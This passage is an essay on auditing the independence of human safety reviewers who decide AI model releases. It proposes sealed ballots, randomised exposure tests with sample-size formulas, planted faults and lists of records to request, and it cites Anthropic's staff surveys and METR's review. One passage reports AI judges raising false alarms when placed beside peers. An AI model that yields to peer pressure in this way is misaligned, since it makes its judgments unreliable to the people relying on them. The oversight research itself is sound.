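A second sealed ballot makes the first measure much more useful. Suppose a panel's average risk score is 2.6 on the first ballot, 1.9 when members speak in the meeting and 2.5 on a sealed ballot afterwards. The spoken average fell by 0.7 points, but members' private average fell by only 0.1, so the other 0.6 did not reflect what they believed. If the second ballot had also averaged 1.9, the discussion would have changed their minds, and the auditor would have to read their reasons to judge whether the change was justified.

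For the second measure, the auditor should count panels rather than people, because one corrected test log can change everyone's mind in the same meeting. If each of ten panels were equally likely to move either way, nine or more would move towards release only about 1% of the time. But a lopsided pattern can arise even when no one has an interest in a launch. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues gave medical faculty made-up scores attributed to other reviewers. The faculty lowered their own very high scores in 64% of cases but raised their very low ones in only 24%.

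The way a company collects answers can also determine in advance which way its estimate of risk will move. Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its Opus 4.6 survey, for instance, could hardly have raised the estimate. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff and kept their first answers. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three more months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after "a clarifying dialogue". That may be right, since some respondents to the Opus 4.6 survey had been thinking of a different threshold. But an interviewer who expects lower answers may influence respondents to give them.

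Unanimity is weak evidence of pressure, because five independent reviewers who are each right 95% of the time will all agree on 77% of cases. A better test is to give a second panel the same file, much as technicians in Gujarat repeated the pollution auditors' measurements. Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* describes a 2012 trial of this kind by Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues. They matched 30 reviewers by expertise, randomly divided them between two panels, and had both panels score the same 65 grant proposals. After discussion, the panels' agreed scores differed by at least two points on a six-point scale for 26% of proposals. The averages of the scores members gave before discussion differed that much for only 14%.

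Anyone who saw only one panel's agreed scores would have thought the questions were more settled than they were. Part of the gap may exist because averages are extreme less often than single scores, and the two methods did equally well on a measure that corrects for chance. A second panel also can't reveal an error that both panels make because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stressed raters make this kind of error.

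The fourth measure is the share of refusals that reviewers later reversed without a new test or a named error, taken from the log of reopened decisions. If reviewers refused 20 models and later reversed six of those refusals, four of them without a new test or a named error, the rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%. Someone who doesn't know how each request to reopen a decision ended should decide which requests contained new evidence. A rate of zero doesn't prove independence, because reviewers who expect to lose may have stopped refusing.

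Surveys can pick up pressure that left no record, but people may underestimate how often they give in to it, as Asch's subjects did. After reviewing the Opus 4.6 survey, METR advised Anthropic to ask more people and to describe what access they had to the model and for how long. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" in the same survey. Anthropic could message individual respondents, so their answers were not anonymous to the people running the survey.

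In a large workforce, a coin toss can protect raters who are asked whether they felt pressure. Each rater tosses a coin in private, ticks "yes" if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal whether that rater felt pressure. If 60% tick "yes", heads account for about 50 points and the other 10 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 20% of raters felt pressure. Even with 100 raters, the margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the method is useless for a team of 12.

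### The randomised exposure test

An auditor can directly measure the effect of a majority on reviewers by creating one. The test needs cases with known answers, such as a safety file with a planted error that makes a dangerous model look safe.

1. Every reviewer judges the cases alone and seals the answers.
2. The auditor randomly divides the reviewers into two arms. One arm sees a message that most other reviewers gave the wrong answer, and the other sees no majority view.
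3. After the same delay, everyone judges the same cases again.
4. The auditor takes the answers that were right at first and counts how many are now wrong.

Suppose each arm judges 100 cases and gets 80 right at first. In the exposed arm, 20 of those 80 answers (25%) switch to wrong. In the other arm, 4 of 80 (5%) do, because people have second thoughts or get tired. The effect of the majority is 25% minus 5%, or 20 percentage points. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 31 points.

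Including a control group that is asked again without seeing peers' answers can greatly change the measured effect of social pressure. In Hu and Qu's tests, the average false-alarm rate of AI judges rose from 36.4% when they judged alone to 56.5% when they were asked again beside silent peers. When the peers gave wrong answers, the rate was 51 points higher than when the judges were alone, so the wrong answers added only 31 points. In the experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues, by contrast, medical faculty who saw only their own score again changed none in 30 reviews, though with so few reviews the true rate of change could still have been as high as 10%.

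An auditor has to decide beforehand how many cases to use. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the test's power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Let a and b be the switching rates in the two arms and p their average. The number of initially right answers needed in each arm is

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

With a = 0.25, b = 0.05 and p = 0.15, this is (0.990 + 0.407)² / 0.04, or about 49. If reviewers get 80% of cases right at first, the auditor needs 62 cases per arm.

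The formula treats every answer as independent. But if each reviewer judges many cases, the auditor learns little more from all the answers of a reviewer who always yields than from one of them. To correct for this, the auditor should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of initially right answers per reviewer and r is the correlation between one reviewer's switches. The last column of the table uses m = 10 and r = 0.2, which multiplies n by 2.8.

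| Switching rates in the two arms | Effect | Right first answers per arm, one per reviewer | Right first answers per arm, ten per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 5% | 20 points | 49 | 137 |
| 15% and 5% | 10 points | 140 | 390 |
| 10% and 5% | 5 points | 435 | 1,220 |

Detecting even the 20-point effect requires 14 reviewers in each arm if each contributes ten right answers. Few safety teams are that large, so companies may have to pool their results. Showing each reviewer a majority opinion on some cases and not on others requires fewer people, but makes it easier for them to guess the test's purpose.

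A reviewer can have good reason to switch her answer. If she and two colleagues are each right 80% of the time, and both colleagues worked separately and disagree with her, the odds are four to one that she is wrong. The 20 points therefore combine informational and normative influence. To separate them, the auditor can have half of the exposed reviewers answer privately and tell the other half that a manager will see their names. Teplitskiy and colleagues kept their reviewers anonymous, so most of the changes they saw were probably informational.

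The auditor should also show some reviewers a correct majority view and count how many of those who first answered wrongly switch to the right answer. Otherwise, a reviewer who never listens to anyone gets a perfect score.

### Planted faults among professional reviewers

For decades, journals have planted errors in papers to see what their reviewers notice. In a 1998 study that Boudreau describes, William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for the Annals of Emergency Medicine a fictitious drug trial containing 10 major and 13 minor errors. In the 203 reviews they returned, the reviewers missed 68% of the major errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a larger study of over 600 BMJ reviewers. Between 418 and 522 of them read each of three altered papers, and on average they found about three or fewer of the nine major errors in each.

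All these reviewers worked alone, so professionals can miss most faults without any pressure from a group. This means an exposure test needs more cases. If safety reviewers got only 30% of cases right at first, the auditor would need 164 cases per arm to collect 49 right answers. Boudreau notes that some reviewers may have noticed errors without mentioning them, and that only 15 of Baxt's 203 reviews recommended accepting the paper. An exposure test should therefore score the reviewer's verdict on the model rather than the number of faults listed.

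A planted fault can also show whether reviewers check welcome results less carefully. In 1977 Michael Mahoney sent 75 referees versions of one paper with the same methods but different results, and 67 returned reviews. The paper contained a deliberate contradiction, which about 31% of referees caught when the results supported the paper's hypothesis and 71% caught when the results went against it. Boudreau warns that the groups were small and the referees varied widely, so chance may explain much of the gap. An AI company could repeat the design, without inventing any colleagues, by planting the same error in a reassuring file and an alarming one.

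### Consent, recognition and missing answers

An exposure test usually involves some deception. Two months before sending the fake paper, Baxt and colleagues' journal told its reviewers that it would soon assess their performance, without saying how or when, and let them opt out. The lead author's institution gave ethics approval. A company could give the same general notice every year, keep managers from learning who opted out, and explain each test afterwards.

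Such a notice may not spoil the test. In a 1998 trial that Boudreau also describes, Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the BMJ had accepted and, with its authors' consent, planted eight errors in it. They told four groups of reviewers that they were part of a study and left a fifth group uninformed. In each of the five groups, reviewers found an average of between 1.7 and 2.1 errors. But each group had only a few dozen reviewers, and the notice didn't mention planted errors.

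Inventing a majority is riskier than planting an error, because reviewers who find out may stop trusting their colleagues' real opinions. The auditor can avoid lying by choosing old cases that most reviewers got wrong and showing the true vote count. These cases will be harder than average, but the comparison stays fair because both arms get the same ones. The test answers must also stay out of real decisions. In the study by Teplitskiy and colleagues, the funder awarded its grants on the first scores alone, so the invented scores couldn't cost an applicant money. Managers should see results only for the whole team, since a list of who yielded would give reviewers a new reason to worry about their reputations.

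Reviewers may recognise a test case. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a trial that used papers from 2004 to 2007 because trainee doctors were unlikely to have read them. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the BMJ team removed authors' names and other identifying features. AI safety reviewers are harder to fool because there are few major models and reviewers remember them. An auditor can change the model's name, dates and scores, ask reviewers afterwards what they thought was happening, and report the results with and without those who guessed correctly.

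Many of the most important safety questions, such as whether a new model could replace a team of weapons specialists, have no known answer. The auditor can instead plant a flaw in the evidence, such as a test of the wrong model version or a summary that omits failed runs. But reviewers can find such flaws by checking the evidence, and Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed more often when they had to judge the lines from memory than when they could see them. A test built on checkable flaws may therefore understate how easily reviewers conform on open questions.

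When a question has no known answer, the auditor can randomly show reviewers higher or lower scores and measure how far the reviewers change their own. Teplitskiy and colleagues did this, and *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* adds a second experiment from another grant competition, bringing the total to 369 evaluators and 97 projects. This method measures influence, but it can't show whether the influence made the judgments worse.

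### When measures become targets

Once a board praises panels for disagreeing, a panel can stage disagreement by having one member vote to hold the model on the first ballot and withdraw the objection on the second. An auditor should suspect this if members take turns dissenting, give reasons that nobody could test, and always withdraw their objections. Reviewers can also shrink the gap between sealed and public judgments by comparing notes before sealing theirs. A manager can lower the number of reversed refusals by asking reviewers to write "needs more time" instead of "no".

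The company should therefore not tie anyone's pay to these measures. After the period ends, the auditor can choose which ones to examine. The auditor can also check whether a dissent led anyone to run a test or correct a file, since these actions are harder to fake than a vote.

### Records an outside auditor should request

For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The existing documents are especially valuable if staff wrote them before they knew that an outsider would read them. An auditor of reviewers' independence should ask for:

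- every sealed judgment, with its time, later versions and the reasons for each change
- the exact files each reviewer had seen before sealing a judgment
- every request to reopen an approval or a refusal, with the evidence offered and the outcome
- blank survey forms, all original answers and the full text of any follow-up messages
- raters' pseudonymous IDs, hours, breaks, workload and earlier assignments, most of which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found are usually unavailable to researchers
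- the plans and results of all exposure tests, including abandoned ones
- a list of reviewers who left, lost a contract or weren't reappointed, with the reasons and their most recent votes
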